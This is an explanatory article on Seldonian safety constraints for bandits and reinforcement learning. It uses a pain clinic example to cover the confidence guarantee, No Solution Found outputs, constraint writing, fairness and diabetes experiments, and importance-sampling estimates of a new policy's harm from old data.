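# Safe exploration in bandits and reinforcement learning: Seldonian constraints and the cost of sparse safety data

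## What a Seldonian safety constraint guarantees

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. To find out whether an untried action beats the usual one, somebody has to try it, which may do harm. Safe exploration is the study of how to learn under that risk. Seldonian algorithms are one approach. They return a new decision rule only if data show, at a confidence level the user sets, that the rule meets a safety constraint. Otherwise, the existing rule stays in place.

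A pain clinic can illustrate the terms used here. In a bandit problem, the simplest setting, the clinic gives each patient one of three drugs and records how much the pain eases, so it learns only about the drug it gave. In a contextual bandit, the clinic first sees facts about the patient, such as age and kidney function, and can use them to choose the drug. In full reinforcement learning, the clinic makes a sequence of decisions, such as setting a dose for the same patient every morning, and each dose affects the patient's state the next day. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, such as "for patients over 65, drug A with probability 0.9 and drug B with probability 0.1". The return is the total reward over one sequence, here the pain relief summed over a hospital stay, usually with later days counting for less. Safe exploration would mean giving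 drug B to some patients to learn whether it works better, without causing more serious bleeding than the clinic will accept. The old policy is the rule the clinic follows today, which produced the logged data and which the clinic considers acceptable.

The approach grew out of two 2015 papers by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* computed a lower confidence bound on a policy's expected return from data that other policies had produced, so nobody had to run the new policy first. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* built on such bounds an algorithm that proposes new policies. Thomas's dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), treated the two problems together. In this early work, "bad" could only mean a return below a floor that the user chose. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, a preprint by Thomas, Castro da Silva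 and colleagues (2017), let the user define the harm separately from the reward. It also introduced the name "Seldonian", after Hari Seldon, the character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* who works with probabilities, whereas Asimov's laws of robotics had demanded certainty. Most later work cites the version published in *Science*, *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019).

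### The condition, term by term

An algorithm is Seldonian if it satisfies

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the whole dataset, containing all of the clinic's records. The algorithm a takes a dataset and returns a policy, so a(D) is the policy it returns for D. The user's measure of undesirable behaviour is g, and a policy is safe when g is at most zero. The clinic might set g to a policy's rate of serious bleeding minus 5 in 100. The largest acceptable probability that the algorithm returns an unsafe policy is δ.

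The constraint applies to the algorithm, a. Before any user supplies data, the designer must ensure that the constraint holds for every g in the class that the algorithm accepts. The user must be able to define harm but need not know the value of g for any policy. Thomas and colleagues (2019) present this division of responsibility as the main purpose of the framework, since the people who apply learning algorithms are often experts in medicine or education and not in statistics.

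The probability in the condition comes from D, the only random thing in the formula. Any particular policy is either safe or unsafe, whether or not anyone knows which, so the condition does not mean "this policy is safe with probability 95%". If the clinic could collect its records afresh a thousand times, each time from the same kind of patients under the same old policy, and run the algorithm on every set, it should expect no more than about fifty unsafe policies when δ is 0.05. In 2015 Thomas and colleagues called a policy safe when the data supported confidence in it, but in the later papers safety is a fact about the policy itself.

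The constraint function g can itself involve a probability, separate from δ. The 2019 supplement gives the example of a tumour classifier for which g is at most zero exactly when the chance of calling a malignant tumour benign is 0.1% or less. A classifier that meets this constraint can still miss some malignant tumours, and δ limits the chance of drawing training data that lead to a classifier with a miss rate above 0.1%. *SMC-ES* (2026), which describes a related method for control systems, uses separate symbols for the two quantities. With confidence 1 − δ, the returned policy breaks the safety constraints or falls short of its promised reward in at most a fraction ε of scenarios. The number in a claim that a system is "95% safe" could refer to either quantity.

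So harm can still occur under a safe policy, and the condition does not make each step safe. In the clinic, g is an average over patients, so a dosing policy could pass even if it were riskier than the old one on the first day of a stay and less risky afterwards. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, an overview by the group behind the framework, argues for requiring high probability instead of certainty, since an algorithm that had to be certain could never act.

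A Seldonian constraint limits how often the algorithm returns an unsafe policy across all datasets, including those on which it returns nothing. It does not limit the share of returned policies that are unsafe, which matters when the algorithm seldom returns one. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), a paper on a neighbouring method, describes a Seldonian algorithm as certifying, with high probability, the solution that it returns, which could be read as a guarantee that 95 of every 100 returned policies are safe. Suppose that, out of 1,000 datasets, the algorithm returns no policy on 940 and a policy on the other 60, of which 50 are unsafe. Unsafe policies then come from 5% of the datasets, so the condition holds at δ = 0.05, although five out of six policies that reach patients are unsafe. The example is extreme, and good candidates make it unlikely, but the condition allows it.

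When there are several constraints, each has its own g and δ, and the guarantee applies to each one separately. With two constraints at δ = 0.05, there is up to a 10% chance that at least one fails. A user who wants both to hold together at a stated confidence has to write them as one constraint.

The guarantee assumes that the process that produced D will stay much the same. Thomas and colleagues noted in 2015 that the guarantee is only approximate when the environment departs from their stationary model, and that advertisers commonly retrain their policies every day because of such drift. The guarantee also does not cover harms that the user did not think to include in g.

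### Split, select, test

Most published Seldonian algorithms have the same three parts. The algorithm first splits the data into candidate data and safety data. It then uses the candidate data to search for a single policy, the candidate policy, that has a high estimated return and looks likely to pass the safety test. Finally, the safety test uses the safety data to compute a high-confidence upper bound on the candidate policy's g. If the bound is at most zero, the algorithm returns the candidate policy. Otherwise, it returns No Solution Found (NSF).

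The guarantee comes entirely from the safety test. UMass Amherst's *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* explains that it holds however the candidate is chosen, provided that the search never uses the safety data. A poor search may leave the user without a good policy, but the chance of returning an unsafe one stays within δ. The candidate could even be a policy trained by a third party, as long as the third party had not seen the safety data. *Conformal Policy Control* says that a Seldonian algorithm cannot regulate such a policy, but this is true only in the sense that the test can accept or reject the policy and cannot adjust it.

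UMass Amherst also warns against calling this "the" Seldonian algorithm, since any procedure that meets the condition is Seldonian. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) still uses the same three parts (split, search and test) to train language models.

NSF counts as safe by definition. The 2019 supplement adds it to the set of possible outputs and sets g(NSF) ≤ 0. (The 2017 preprint prints g(NSF) > 0, which must be a typo, because returning NSF would then always violate the constraint.) The definition is reasonable when a working policy is already in place: if the clinic gets NSF, it keeps prescribing as before, and no patient is worse off than under the rule it had already accepted. Returning NSF is no longer safe when there is no old policy or the old policy is doing harm, and Thomas and colleagues concede that the framework may not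 suit problems that require a new decision.

An algorithm that returned NSF on every dataset would therefore be Seldonian, so the guarantee alone is not evidence that a method is useful. Readers also need to know how often the method returns a policy, from how much data, and how good that policy is.

Whether an algorithm is Seldonian or quasi-Seldonian depends on the upper bound in its safety test. Seldonian algorithms can use bounds that hold for any distribution of outcomes under minor, checkable conditions, such as a known range. These bounds tend to be so conservative that the algorithm may need an impractical amount of data before it returns a solution. Quasi-Seldonian algorithms use tighter bounds that rely on an approximation, most often that the sample mean is normally distributed, so the true probability of returning an unsafe solution may somewhat exceed δ. Thomas and colleagues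 ask designers to state such assumptions, and they object to relabeling a quasi-Seldonian algorithm as Seldonian by declaring that it applies only where the approximation is exact. The term is sometimes used more loosely, as in UMass Amherst's tutorial, which calls its algorithm Seldonian although the safety test assumes a normal sample mean. The 2019 supplement labels the same algorithm quasi-Seldonian.

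### What a penalty or an estimated cost leaves open

The more familiar way to discourage harm is to subtract it from the reward. The clinic would score each policy by its pain relief minus λ times its rate of serious bleeding, then look for the policy with the highest score. That policy may cause too much bleeding in exchange for relief if λ is too small, while a λ that is too large makes relief hardly affect the choice.

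Thomas and colleagues use a simulation to show how hard it is to set the penalty weight λ. They simulate a population of job applicants in two equally large groups and fit a line that predicts aptitude, on a scale of roughly −3 to 3, from résumé quality, using 1,000 applicants at a time. The ordinary fit overrates one group relative to the other by 0.67 on average, and even unlimited data would not remove this gap. Setting λ to about 4.9 reduces the gap to 0.1, but they found that value by drawing a thousand fresh training sets from a population whose distribution they knew, which no real user can do. According to the 2017 preprint, halving λ leaves the gap well above 0.1, and doubling it needlessly reduces accuracy. λ is also harder to choose than a limit on the gap because it has no natural unit, whereas a user can say what a gap of 0.1 means.

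The Seldonian condition limits how often a single dataset leads to a gap above 0.1, whereas even the right λ only holds the gap to 0.1 on average over many datasets. With little data, a fitted model can show no gap on the sample but a wide one on new applicants, and increasing the penalty does not reveal this.

A hard limit on estimated harm has the same weakness. Suppose the clinic searches for the policy with the highest return among those whose *estimated* bleeding rate is at most 5 in 100. If a policy's true rate is slightly above 5 in 100, an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low will fall under the limit in nearly half of all datasets. The search makes this worse because, among many policies, it tends to select those that happen to look better in the data than they are. Requiring high confidence for each policy separately, then letting the algorithm return any policy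 that qualifies, also fails. The 2019 supplement shows that the probability of returning an unsafe policy can then be as high as δ times the number of policies, up to 1. At δ = 0.05, it can reach 1 with twenty policies. The Seldonian algorithm therefore selects a single candidate and tests it on safety data that were not used to select it.

The chance-constrained program, a classical technique, limits the probability that a solution does harm in a random future environment. It usually assumes that the distribution of those environments is known, but the clinic has only records and doesn't know the distribution.

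Experiments show this difference. In the 2019 paper, Thomas and colleagues trained classifiers on the records of 43,303 Brazilian students to predict whether a student's grade average would exceed 3.0. They tested five definitions of fairness one at a time, with δ at 0.05 and 250 trials, and compared their own algorithms with Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, two methods that build a fairness requirement into training. Both rival methods always returned a classifier, and each behaved unfairly under at least one definition. The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms enforced all five definitions and sometimes returned no classifier when data were scarce. This experiment covers only classification, and the framework's inventors ran it. Still, the results fit the argument, and the same pattern appears in the paper's simulated diabetes study, where an algorithm that merely penalised low blood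 sugar often returned policies that made it more common.

### Two ways for a constraint to bind

A constraint binds when it, and not the reward, decides which policy comes back. There are two quite different reasons why it might.

The policies with higher reward may really be unsafe. If the drug that relieves pain best causes serious bleeding in 7 patients out of 100, a limit of 5 rules it out even if the risk is estimated perfectly. In some cases, no policy can meet all of the user's constraints. In the simulation with job applicants, the two groups differ by 2 points in average aptitude. A user might require both equal average predictions and equal average errors across the groups. Since the gap in predictions equals the gap in errors plus those 2 points, the two gaps cannot both be near zero, and any Seldonian algorithm should return NSF with high probability however much data it gets.

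A Seldonian algorithm can return No Solution Found (NSF) even when a policy is safe, because the safety data may be too sparse to show it. Suppose the limit is bleeding in 5% of patients and a new policy causes it in 4%. The policy's margin, the distance between its true harm and the limit, is 1 percentage point. If the safety data give an estimate of exactly 4% but the upper bound adds 1.5 points for chance, the bound is 5.5% and the algorithm returns NSF. With enough further data, the allowance might shrink to 0.8 points, and the same policy would pass with a bound of 4.8%.

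*Certified Safety Curation* (2026) reports a run in which a related method refused to return a policy that met its cost budget. The method is not Seldonian, but it also refuses when it cannot certify a policy. The run was on a benchmark task called PointGoal2, and the refused policy turned out to have a cost of 21.0 against a budget of 25. This single run shows that such refusals happen, but not how often.

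According to UMass Amherst, an algorithm may return No Solution Found (NSF) because the constraint is impossible to satisfy or because it requires very high confidence from little data. The output is the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. More safety data will help a safe policy that lacks evidence, but not an unsafe one, for which the user has to accept more harm or give up the reward. A constraint can also limit the result when the algorithm does return a policy. The candidate search skips policies predicted to fail the safety test, so with little data it may choose a cautious policy that passes easily. The clinic then gets a small improvement and no sign that a larger, equally safe one was available.

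## Write the constraint

The user of a Seldonian algorithm supplies g and δ. To write g, the user must decide what counts as harm, what to compare it with, and how large an increase to accept. Suppose the pain clinic now chooses between two treatments. Its old policy gives treatment A with probability 0.9 and treatment B with probability 0.1, and the clinic is considering giving B more often. For each patient, it records the treatment, the pain relief and whether serious bleeding followed.

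### Label the harm

For reinforcement learning, Thomas and colleagues write the constraint in their 2017 preprint as

g(θ) = E[r′(H) | θ0] − E[r′(H) | θ]

Here θ0 is the old policy, θ is the new one, and E means the average over many histories. A history H is everything that happens in one sequence of decisions. At the clinic, which makes one decision per patient, it is one patient's record. The function r′ is a second reward that scores only harm, separate from the reward the algorithm maximises. The simplest choice sets r′(H) to −1 if harm occurred in H and to 0 otherwise. With this choice, the average of r′ is minus the harm rate, so g is the new policy's harm rate minus the old policy's. A new policy is safe if it does not raise the harm rate.

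To supply r′, the clinic only has to mark the patients who bled. The UMass Amherst tutorial *Advanced Topics* points out that labelling is easiest in reinforcement learning, where the user labels only outcomes that occurred. For a classifier, the user may have to say whether each possible prediction about each case would be harmful. A program that predicts a number has infinitely many possible predictions, so the user has to supply a labelling function.

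A label can miss harm. If the clinic stops recording at discharge, a policy that causes bleeding a week later can pass, and a trained model that supplies the labels may miss some cases. Reasonable definitions of fairness can also give different results for the same program. Thomas and colleagues imagine a program that predicts which university applicants will graduate. It predicts that every man will graduate, and its predictions for women are all correct. If only half of the men would graduate, the program overestimates by 0.5 on average for men and by 0 for women, so it would violate a constraint on the gap in average error. Equality of opportunity, a common definition of fairness, considers only the applicants who would graduate. The program is right about all of them, so it meets this definition.

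### Choose a fixed limit or a comparison

The formula above is a relative constraint because it compares the new policy with the old one. An absolute constraint replaces the old policy's harm rate with a number p chosen by the user, so g is the new policy's harm rate minus p.

A fixed limit makes sense when the number has a meaning independent of the data, as a regulator's ceiling does. The algorithm also has to bound only one unknown rate instead of two. But the old policy may itself exceed the limit. If the clinic sets p at 0.04 and its old policy has a bleeding rate of 0.047, every NSF leaves in place a policy that exceeds the clinic's own limit. A relative constraint avoids this because its baseline is the harm the clinic already accepts.

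A relative constraint can let the harm rate drift upward, though. Suppose each change may add up to 0.005 to the rate, and each new policy then becomes the baseline for the next. Ten changes could take the rate from 0.047 to 0.097 without any of them breaking its constraint. The clinic can prevent this by comparing every new policy with the first one, or by adding an absolute ceiling as a second constraint.

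### Set the tolerance and δ

The tolerance is the increase in harm over the old policy that the user will accept. The user subtracts it from g:

g(θ) = new harm rate − old harm rate − tolerance

With a tolerance of zero, a new policy will pass regularly only if it is *less* harmful than the old one, by enough to detect in the data. A policy that is exactly as harmful has g = 0, and a valid upper bound on g will fall to zero or below in only about a fraction δ of datasets, however large. A clinic that wanted better pain relief with no more bleeding would therefore reject most policies that improved pain relief and left bleeding unchanged. A small positive tolerance gives such policies some margin.

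The algorithm may use all the tolerance it is given. In their work on predictions, Thomas and colleagues observe that when accuracy and fairness conflict, more data brings the solution to just inside the limit. A user who wants less harm than the limit allows can keep the constraint and also add a penalty to the objective. Thomas and colleagues tested this on the Brazilian student records, predicting grade averages with a limit of 0.05 on the gap between men's and women's average prediction errors. Ordinary linear regression left a gap of 0.28. The constraint alone reduced it to 0.03, and the constraint with a penalty of weight 1 reduced it to 0.00. A penalty of weight 0.1 left a gap of 0.26 by itself but 0.03 with the constraint, so the constraint can greatly limit the damage from a badly chosen penalty.

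Studies in this field usually set δ to 0.05, but the framework gives no reason to prefer that value, and the choice should depend on how often the algorithm will run. If it runs separately on each patient's data, δ = 0.05 allows up to one patient in twenty to receive an unsafe policy. The value of δ also doesn't reflect how unsafe a policy is, since a policy that barely exceeds the limit and one that doubles the harm rate each count as one failure. A user who worries more about large increases can put two constraints on the same harm, for instance a tolerance of 0.005 at δ = 0.05 and one of 0.02 at δ = 0.001.

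Each extra constraint usually raises the amount of data needed and makes it harder to tell what caused an NSF. The user has to fix g and δ before the safety test. If the clinic loosened the tolerance after an NSF and reran the test on the same safety data until something passed, the guarantee would no longer hold.

### The diabetes study

Thomas and colleagues tested a relative constraint with zero tolerance on insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes. They used a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials. People with this condition inject insulin before meals. Too little leaves their blood sugar high. Too much can make it dangerously low, which is called hypoglycaemia, and severe episodes can triple a patient's five-year mortality. The dose follows a formula:

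injection = (blood glucose − target) / CF + meal size / CR

A doctor sets CR and CF for each patient, usually by an educated guess, and adjusts them every three to six months. In the study, the old policy drew a new pair of values at random each day, with CR between 8.5 and 11 and CF between 10 and 15. Each simulated day was one history. The range contained near-optimal settings, around CR = 10, and dangerous ones, around CR = 8.5. The algorithm could replace this range with any of 27 narrower ones, each covering a quarter of the original.

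The reward penalised deviations in blood sugar from 6 mmol/L, with twice the weight on low readings. The harm score r′ penalised only the low readings, in proportion to the square of the distance below 6. A reading of 3 therefore adds as much to the penalty as nine readings of 5, and a policy could pass while causing more mild lows if it caused fewer severe ones. Thomas and colleagues set δ at 0.05. For comparison, they ran a standard algorithm with no constraint, which estimated the reward of each of the 27 ranges from the same data and returned the range with the highest estimate.

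In 200 trials, the standard algorithm often returned a range that increased hypoglycaemia, although its reward penalised this. The preprint plots the rates without printing them, but reports that the algorithm needed roughly 75 days of data before at least 95% of its choices were safe. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm never returned a range that increased hypoglycaemia. It sometimes made a change with as little as one month of data, frequently did so from about 100 to 150 days, and almost always did by six months. Thomas and colleagues see the lag between 75 days and 100 to 150 days as a consequence of the guarantee, and call it minor. It does seem minor, since a doctor without a simulator cannot know that the standard algorithm becomes reasonably safe on day 75.

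No failures in 200 trials means the true failure rate is probably below about 1.5%, but only for this one simulated patient. Thomas and colleagues deliberately used a single patient, to show that the standard approach can do harm and that a safe alternative can work with a realistic amount of data. A rough model of the patient helped by making the algorithm's estimates less noisy. Without the model, the algorithm sometimes increased hypoglycaemia, though in well under 5% of trials. It also helped that the old range included dangerous settings, which left harm to remove. If the doctor had started from a good range, there would have been little improvement to demonstrate with a zero tolerance.

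A later re-creation suggests that the amount of data required varies from one patient to another. Seldonian Toolkit's *Seldonian reinforcement learning for safe diabetes treatment*, a tutorial for a software package, used a different simulator and a virtual patient chosen for less volatile blood sugar. Its algorithm never broke the constraint in 100 trials. It found its first solutions with about 15 days of data but needed about 1,000 days to find one every time, compared with roughly 180 in the original study. An unconstrained version still broke the constraint with up to 100 days of data.

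The tutorial also turned the comparison into a fixed limit. Its developers simulated 5,000 days under the old policy, found an average harm score of about −5.4, and required the new policy to score at least −5.4. The error in that average is small with so many days. A clinic with 100 days of records should not set its limit this way, because it would be treating a noisy estimate as exact. If the old policy looks more harmful in the records than it is, the limit becomes too loose. The original study avoided this by putting a confidence bound on the old policy's score as well as on the new one's.

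### Check what the average hides

The average rate of harm can fall while the rate in one group rises. Suppose one patient in ten has weak kidneys. Treatment A causes serious bleeding in 5% of patients, whether or not their kidneys are weak. Treatment B causes it in 11% of patients with weak kidneys and 1% of the others, or 2% overall. If the clinic moves everyone to B, the overall rate falls from 4.7% to 2%, which easily meets the constraint, but the rate among patients with weak kidneys rises from 5.6% to 11%.

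The clinic can prevent this by writing a separate constraint for each group it wants to protect. It has to think of each group in advance and record who belongs to it, and it will have less data for bounding the harm to each one.

Metevier, Giguere and colleagues (2019) deliberately built a case like this in *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees*. Their algorithm, RobinHood, applies the Seldonian approach to contextual bandits that learn only from logged data. They recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave each person a randomly chosen tutorial and then a ten-question test, with the test score as the reward. One experiment included a tutorial that taught men correctly and gave women false information. Women who took it scored close to zero, but it still had the highest average score of all the tutorials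 because men scored so well and made up so much of the reweighted data.

RobinHood's two constraints were that the expected score for women could not fall below the women's average in the logged data, and that the expected score for men could not fall more than half a point below the men's average. POEM and Offset Tree, two standard methods that only maximise reward, often chose the biased tutorial however much data they had. RobinHood frequently chose a different tutorial, with a high score among those that met the constraints.

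### Combine several unknown quantities

Some constraints involve more than one unknown quantity, such as the difference between two groups' harm rates or the ratio of their approval rates. RobinHood lets the user type g as a formula built from base variables, which are unknown quantities the algorithm can bound from data. The formula can use arithmetic, absolute values and maxima. UMass Amherst credits this interface to Stephen Giguere, one of RobinHood's designers.

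The algorithm reads the formula as a tree, with the base variables at the bottom. It computes a confidence interval for each base variable, dividing δ among them so that all the intervals hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. It then works up the tree, combining intervals at each operation to cover the worst case, until it has an interval for g. The safety test uses the upper end of that interval as its bound.

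Suppose the clinic wants women's and men's bleeding rates under the new policy to differ by at most 0.03. It types g = |women's rate − men's rate| − 0.03. The table shows the calculation at each step up the tree for two datasets. Both give estimates of 0.04 for women and 0.045 for men, but the smaller dataset gives intervals twice as wide.

| Step | Larger dataset | Smaller dataset |
|---|---|---|
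| Women's rate | 0.030 to 0.050 | 0.020 to 0.060 |
| Men's rate | 0.035 to 0.055 | 0.025 to 0.065 |
| Women's rate − men's rate | −0.025 to 0.015 | −0.045 to 0.035 |
| Absolute value | 0 to 0.025 | 0 to 0.045 |
| Subtract 0.03 | −0.030 to −0.005 | −0.030 to 0.015 |
| Result | Pass | NSF |

The intervals widen on the way up the tree. Subtracting one interval from another adds their widths, because the women's rate might be at the top of its interval while the men's is at the bottom. If the groups are independent, both estimates are unlikely to be that far off in opposite directions. If the clinic estimated the difference directly, two independent errors of ±0.01 would combine to about ±0.014, but the tree gives ±0.02. So a user who can estimate g as a single average should do that.

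Division can be much worse, because if the interval for the denominator includes zero, the ratio has no upper limit and the policy cannot pass. This is a danger when harm is rare. A clinic that wants bleeding to rise by no more than a tenth could write g as the new rate divided by the old rate, minus 1.1, but the new rate minus 1.1 times the old rate is better. Both versions count the same policies as safe, but the clinic can estimate the second as a single average.

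Mentioning each base variable only once can also narrow the interval, because the tree treats two mentions of the same variable as if they could take different values. Suppose x is the fraction of all patients who are women with bleeding and y is the fraction who are men with bleeding, each with an interval from 0.02 to 0.04. Women's share of the patients with bleeding is x / (x + y), and the tree gives it an interval from 0.25 to 1. If the share is written as 1 / (1 + y/x), the interval is 0.33 to 0.67.

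Ratios are also easy to get wrong on paper. In a second application, Metevier and colleagues used records of German loan applicants and required similar approval rates for men and women. Their formula takes the larger of two ratios, men's rate over women's and women's over men's, and subtracts 1 + ε, with ε set to −0.8. But the larger of a number and its reciprocal is always at least 1, so g would be at least 0.8 for every policy and RobinHood could only return NSF. RobinHood did return policies, so the experiment must have used another formula, perhaps the common rule that the lower approval rate be at least 80% of the higher. A user can catch this kind of mistake by calculating g for an obviously acceptable policy, such as approving everyone, which gives equal rates but would fail the printed constraint.

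A third application used records of criminal defendants, and RobinHood had to keep the gap between white and black defendants' chances of a favourable decision within 0.1. Metevier and colleagues ran 30 trials of each tutoring experiment and 50 of each of the other two, all with δ at 0.05. They also tested a version that applied the same constraints to all the data, with no separate safety test. In every experiment, that version returned unfair policies too often until it had enough data, and the amount it needed varied between experiments. RobinHood returned NSF when data were scarce. With more data, and where fairness and reward did not conflict, it earned about as much reward as the unconstrained methods.

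The experiments ran too few trials to check a 5% limit, since even 30 trials with no unfair policies would be compatible with a true failure rate of almost 10%. The guarantee rests on a proof, but it holds only approximately here because the experiments used Student's t-test, which assumes normally distributed averages. Metevier and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, if some policy meets the constraints by some margin, the chance that RobinHood returns a fair policy approaches 1 as the data grow. The proof does not establish how much data that takes.

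*Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) argues that RobinHood would be hard to scale to large datasets with many features, because it searches for policies by trial and error and has to meet a high-probability guarantee. RobinHood's own experiments do not test this, because the loan data had only 20 features and the algorithm trained on at most 400 applicants. In the published NeurIPS reviews of the RobinHood paper (2019), one reviewer thought that the paper relied too heavily on the word "fair", when RobinHood makes a model adhere to statistical properties. That objection seems right, and it also applies to the word "safe".

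### The clinic's constraint in numbers

The clinic decides to count serious bleeding as harm, to compare with the old policy, and to accept an increase of at most 0.005, with δ = 0.05. The true bleeding rates are 0.05 on treatment A and 0.02 on treatment B, and B also relieves pain better. Neither the clinic nor the algorithm knows this. The old policy's harm rate is

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.047

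so a new policy is safe if its rate is at most 0.052. A policy that gives B with probability q has a harm rate of 0.05 − 0.03q, and therefore

g = (0.05 − 0.03q) − 0.047 − 0.005 = −0.002 − 0.03q

This is below zero for every q between 0 and 1, so every such policy is safe. Giving B to everyone has the largest margin, 0.032, and the best pain relief. If the clinic knew the true rates, it would immediately switch all its patients to B. But it has only the old policy's records. In a thousand of them, only about 100 patients received B, and about two of those bled.

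## Estimate a new policy's harm from the old policy's data

The clinic wants to know how many patients would bleed if everyone received treatment B, but its records come from a policy that gave B to only one patient in ten. Researchers call this problem off-policy evaluation. Seldonian algorithms for bandits and reinforcement learning usually handle it with importance sampling, which gives more weight to records whose actions the new policy would choose more often than the old one did.

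### Reweight each record

A policy's harm rate is the average of the treatments' harm rates, weighted by how often the policy gives each treatment. Multiplying and dividing by the old policy's probabilities leaves the total unchanged but turns it into an average over the kind of records the clinic has:

new harm rate = Σ new(a) × harm(a) = Σ old(a) × [new(a) / old(a)] × harm(a)

The sum runs over the treatments a, and new(a) and old(a) are the probabilities that the new and old policies give treatment a. The ratio in brackets is the importance weight. The clinic scores each record with its weight if the patient bled and 0 otherwise, then averages the scores to estimate the new policy's bleeding rate. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that over many datasets it would average out to the true rate.

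Importance sampling doesn't need a model of which patients bleed, but it needs the probability with which the old policy chose each logged action. Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial H* requires this probability for every logged action. If the clinic's doctors also considered something they did not record, such as how frail a patient looked, the logged probabilities would be wrong and the estimate could be biased.

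For "always B", the weight is 1 / 0.1 = 10 on B and 0 on A. A record scores 10 if the patient received B and bled, which has probability 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. The mean score is therefore 0.02, the true harm rate of B, and the variance is

10² × 0.002 − 0.02² ≈ 0.20

If the clinic gave everyone B and counted the bleeds, the variance per patient would be 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.02. So the clinic needs about ten old records to learn as much as it would from one patient treated under the new policy.

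Effective sample size expresses this loss as a number of records. It is roughly the number of records divided by the mean squared weight, and is estimated from the data as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For "always B", the mean squared weight is 0.1 × 10² = 10, so 1,000 records have an effective sample size of 100, which is about the number of patients who received B.

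Few rare events will occur even among 100 patients. The clinic should expect two bleeds on B in its 1,000 records. But about one in seven such datasets will have none, so the estimated harm of "always B" will be zero. Another one in seven will have at least four, so the estimate will be at least twice the true rate.

### Check that the old policy tried every action

Importance sampling fails when the new policy would take an action that the old policy never took. Suppose the clinic considers a treatment C that no patient has received. Every record then has a weight of 0 under "always C", so the estimated harm is zero. To avoid this failure, the old policy must give some probability to every action that the new policy might take in each situation, a condition called support. If the old policy is deterministic, meaning it always chooses the same action in the same situation, this condition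 rules out any new policy that acts differently.

In his dissertation, Thomas proves that when the new policy can take actions the old policy never took, importance sampling either underestimates a nonnegative quantity or estimates it correctly. This error did not compromise safety in early work, which required the return to stay above a minimum, because it only made a policy with untested actions look worse than it was. When the quantity is harm, the same error makes an untested treatment look safer than it is.

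The simplest remedy is to exclude policies that would take unsupported actions. The average weight should be close to 1, so it offers a partial check. A policy that gives C to 30% of patients would have an average weight of about 0.7.

The clinic could also estimate the rate of *not* bleeding and subtract it from 1. An untried treatment would then appear to harm everyone, and the policy would fail the safety test. But most patients don't bleed, so many more records receive a score of 10, and the variance for "always B" rises from 0.20 to 8.84.

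### Estimate the difference from the old policy

The clinic's constraint concerns the difference between two harm rates. Each record counts towards the old policy's rate with a weight of 1, so the clinic can subtract 1 from the importance weight and estimate the difference in one step. A patient who bled on B scores 10 − 1 = +9, a patient who bled on A scores 0 − 1 = −1, and anyone who did not bleed scores 0. The mean is

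9 × 0.002 − 1 × 0.045 = −0.027

which is the true difference between 0.02 and 0.047. The variance is about 0.206. With 1,000 records, the standard error is 0.014, or about half the size of the difference. If the clinic estimated the two rates from separate sets of records, each as large as the whole, the variances would add up to about 0.244.

*Δ-OPE* (2024) shows when the difference between two policies' values is easier to estimate than a single policy's value. This depends on the covariance between the two policies' scores, meaning how far they rise and fall together. "Always B" has little in common with the old policy, so the variance of the difference is slightly larger than that of B's harm rate alone. A policy that gives B with probability 0.2 has much more in common with the old policy. In its difference estimate, a bleed on B scores +1 and a bleed on A scores about −0.11. The variance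 of the difference is 0.0025, compared with 0.042 for that policy's harm rate alone.

### Long sequences of decisions

When the clinic sets a dose every morning, each history contains many decisions. The probability of a history is a product: the chance that the patient arrives in a certain condition, times the chance that the policy chooses a certain dose, times the chance that the patient responds in a certain way, and so on. The patient's responses have the same probabilities under both policies, so they cancel when the clinic divides one product by the other. This leaves

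w = [new(a₁ | s₁) / old(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [new(a_T | s_T) / old(a_T | s_T)]

where s is the situation at each step, a is the action, and T is the number of steps, also called the horizon. The clinic can compute w without knowing how patients respond to the drug, and multiplying it by the harm in the history still gives an unbiased estimate.

The weights spread out quickly as the horizon grows. Suppose that at each step the old policy chooses a high or a low dose with probability 0.5 each, and the new policy chooses the high dose with probability 0.9. Each step then multiplies the weight by 1.8 or 0.2. This factor averages 1 under the old policy, but its square averages 1.64, so the mean squared weight is about 141 after 10 steps and 19,800 after 20.

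A thousand histories of 10 steps would have an effective sample size of about 7. With 20 steps, the clinic would need almost 20,000 histories to match one history collected under the new policy. Under that policy, 96% of histories would include the high dose at least 16 times out of 20, but only 0.6% of the old histories do. The most extreme history, with 20 high doses, has a weight of about 127,000 and occurs about once in a million histories under the old policy. If the largest weights are missing from the data, the effective sample size computed from them will be too high.

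*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) calls this problem the "curse of horizon". It can arise even with ideal data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) considers a uniformly random old policy and a deterministic new one. With two actions, half of the remaining histories stop matching the new policy's choices at every step, although even a moderately large dataset should contain enough information to evaluate that policy.

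Other methods can use that information by combining parts of different histories, provided the records capture everything about the present that affects the future. If they don't, the variance of general-purpose methods usually grows exponentially with the horizon, according to *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026). A clinic rarely measures everything that matters about a patient, so it should assume it has this problem. The problem is much smaller when the new policy is close to the old one. If the new policy chose the high dose with probability 0.55 instead of 0.9, the mean squared weight after 20 steps would be only 1.22.

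### Choose an estimator

Later actions cannot affect earlier harm, so per-decision importance sampling weights the harm at each step only by the ratios up to that step. In the dosing example, harm on day 3 gets a weight whose mean square is 4.4, even if the stay lasts 20 days. The estimate remains unbiased, but the total harm has to be a sum over steps. "Bled at any time during the stay" can be written as such a sum if the clinic counts only the first bleed, on the day it occurs.

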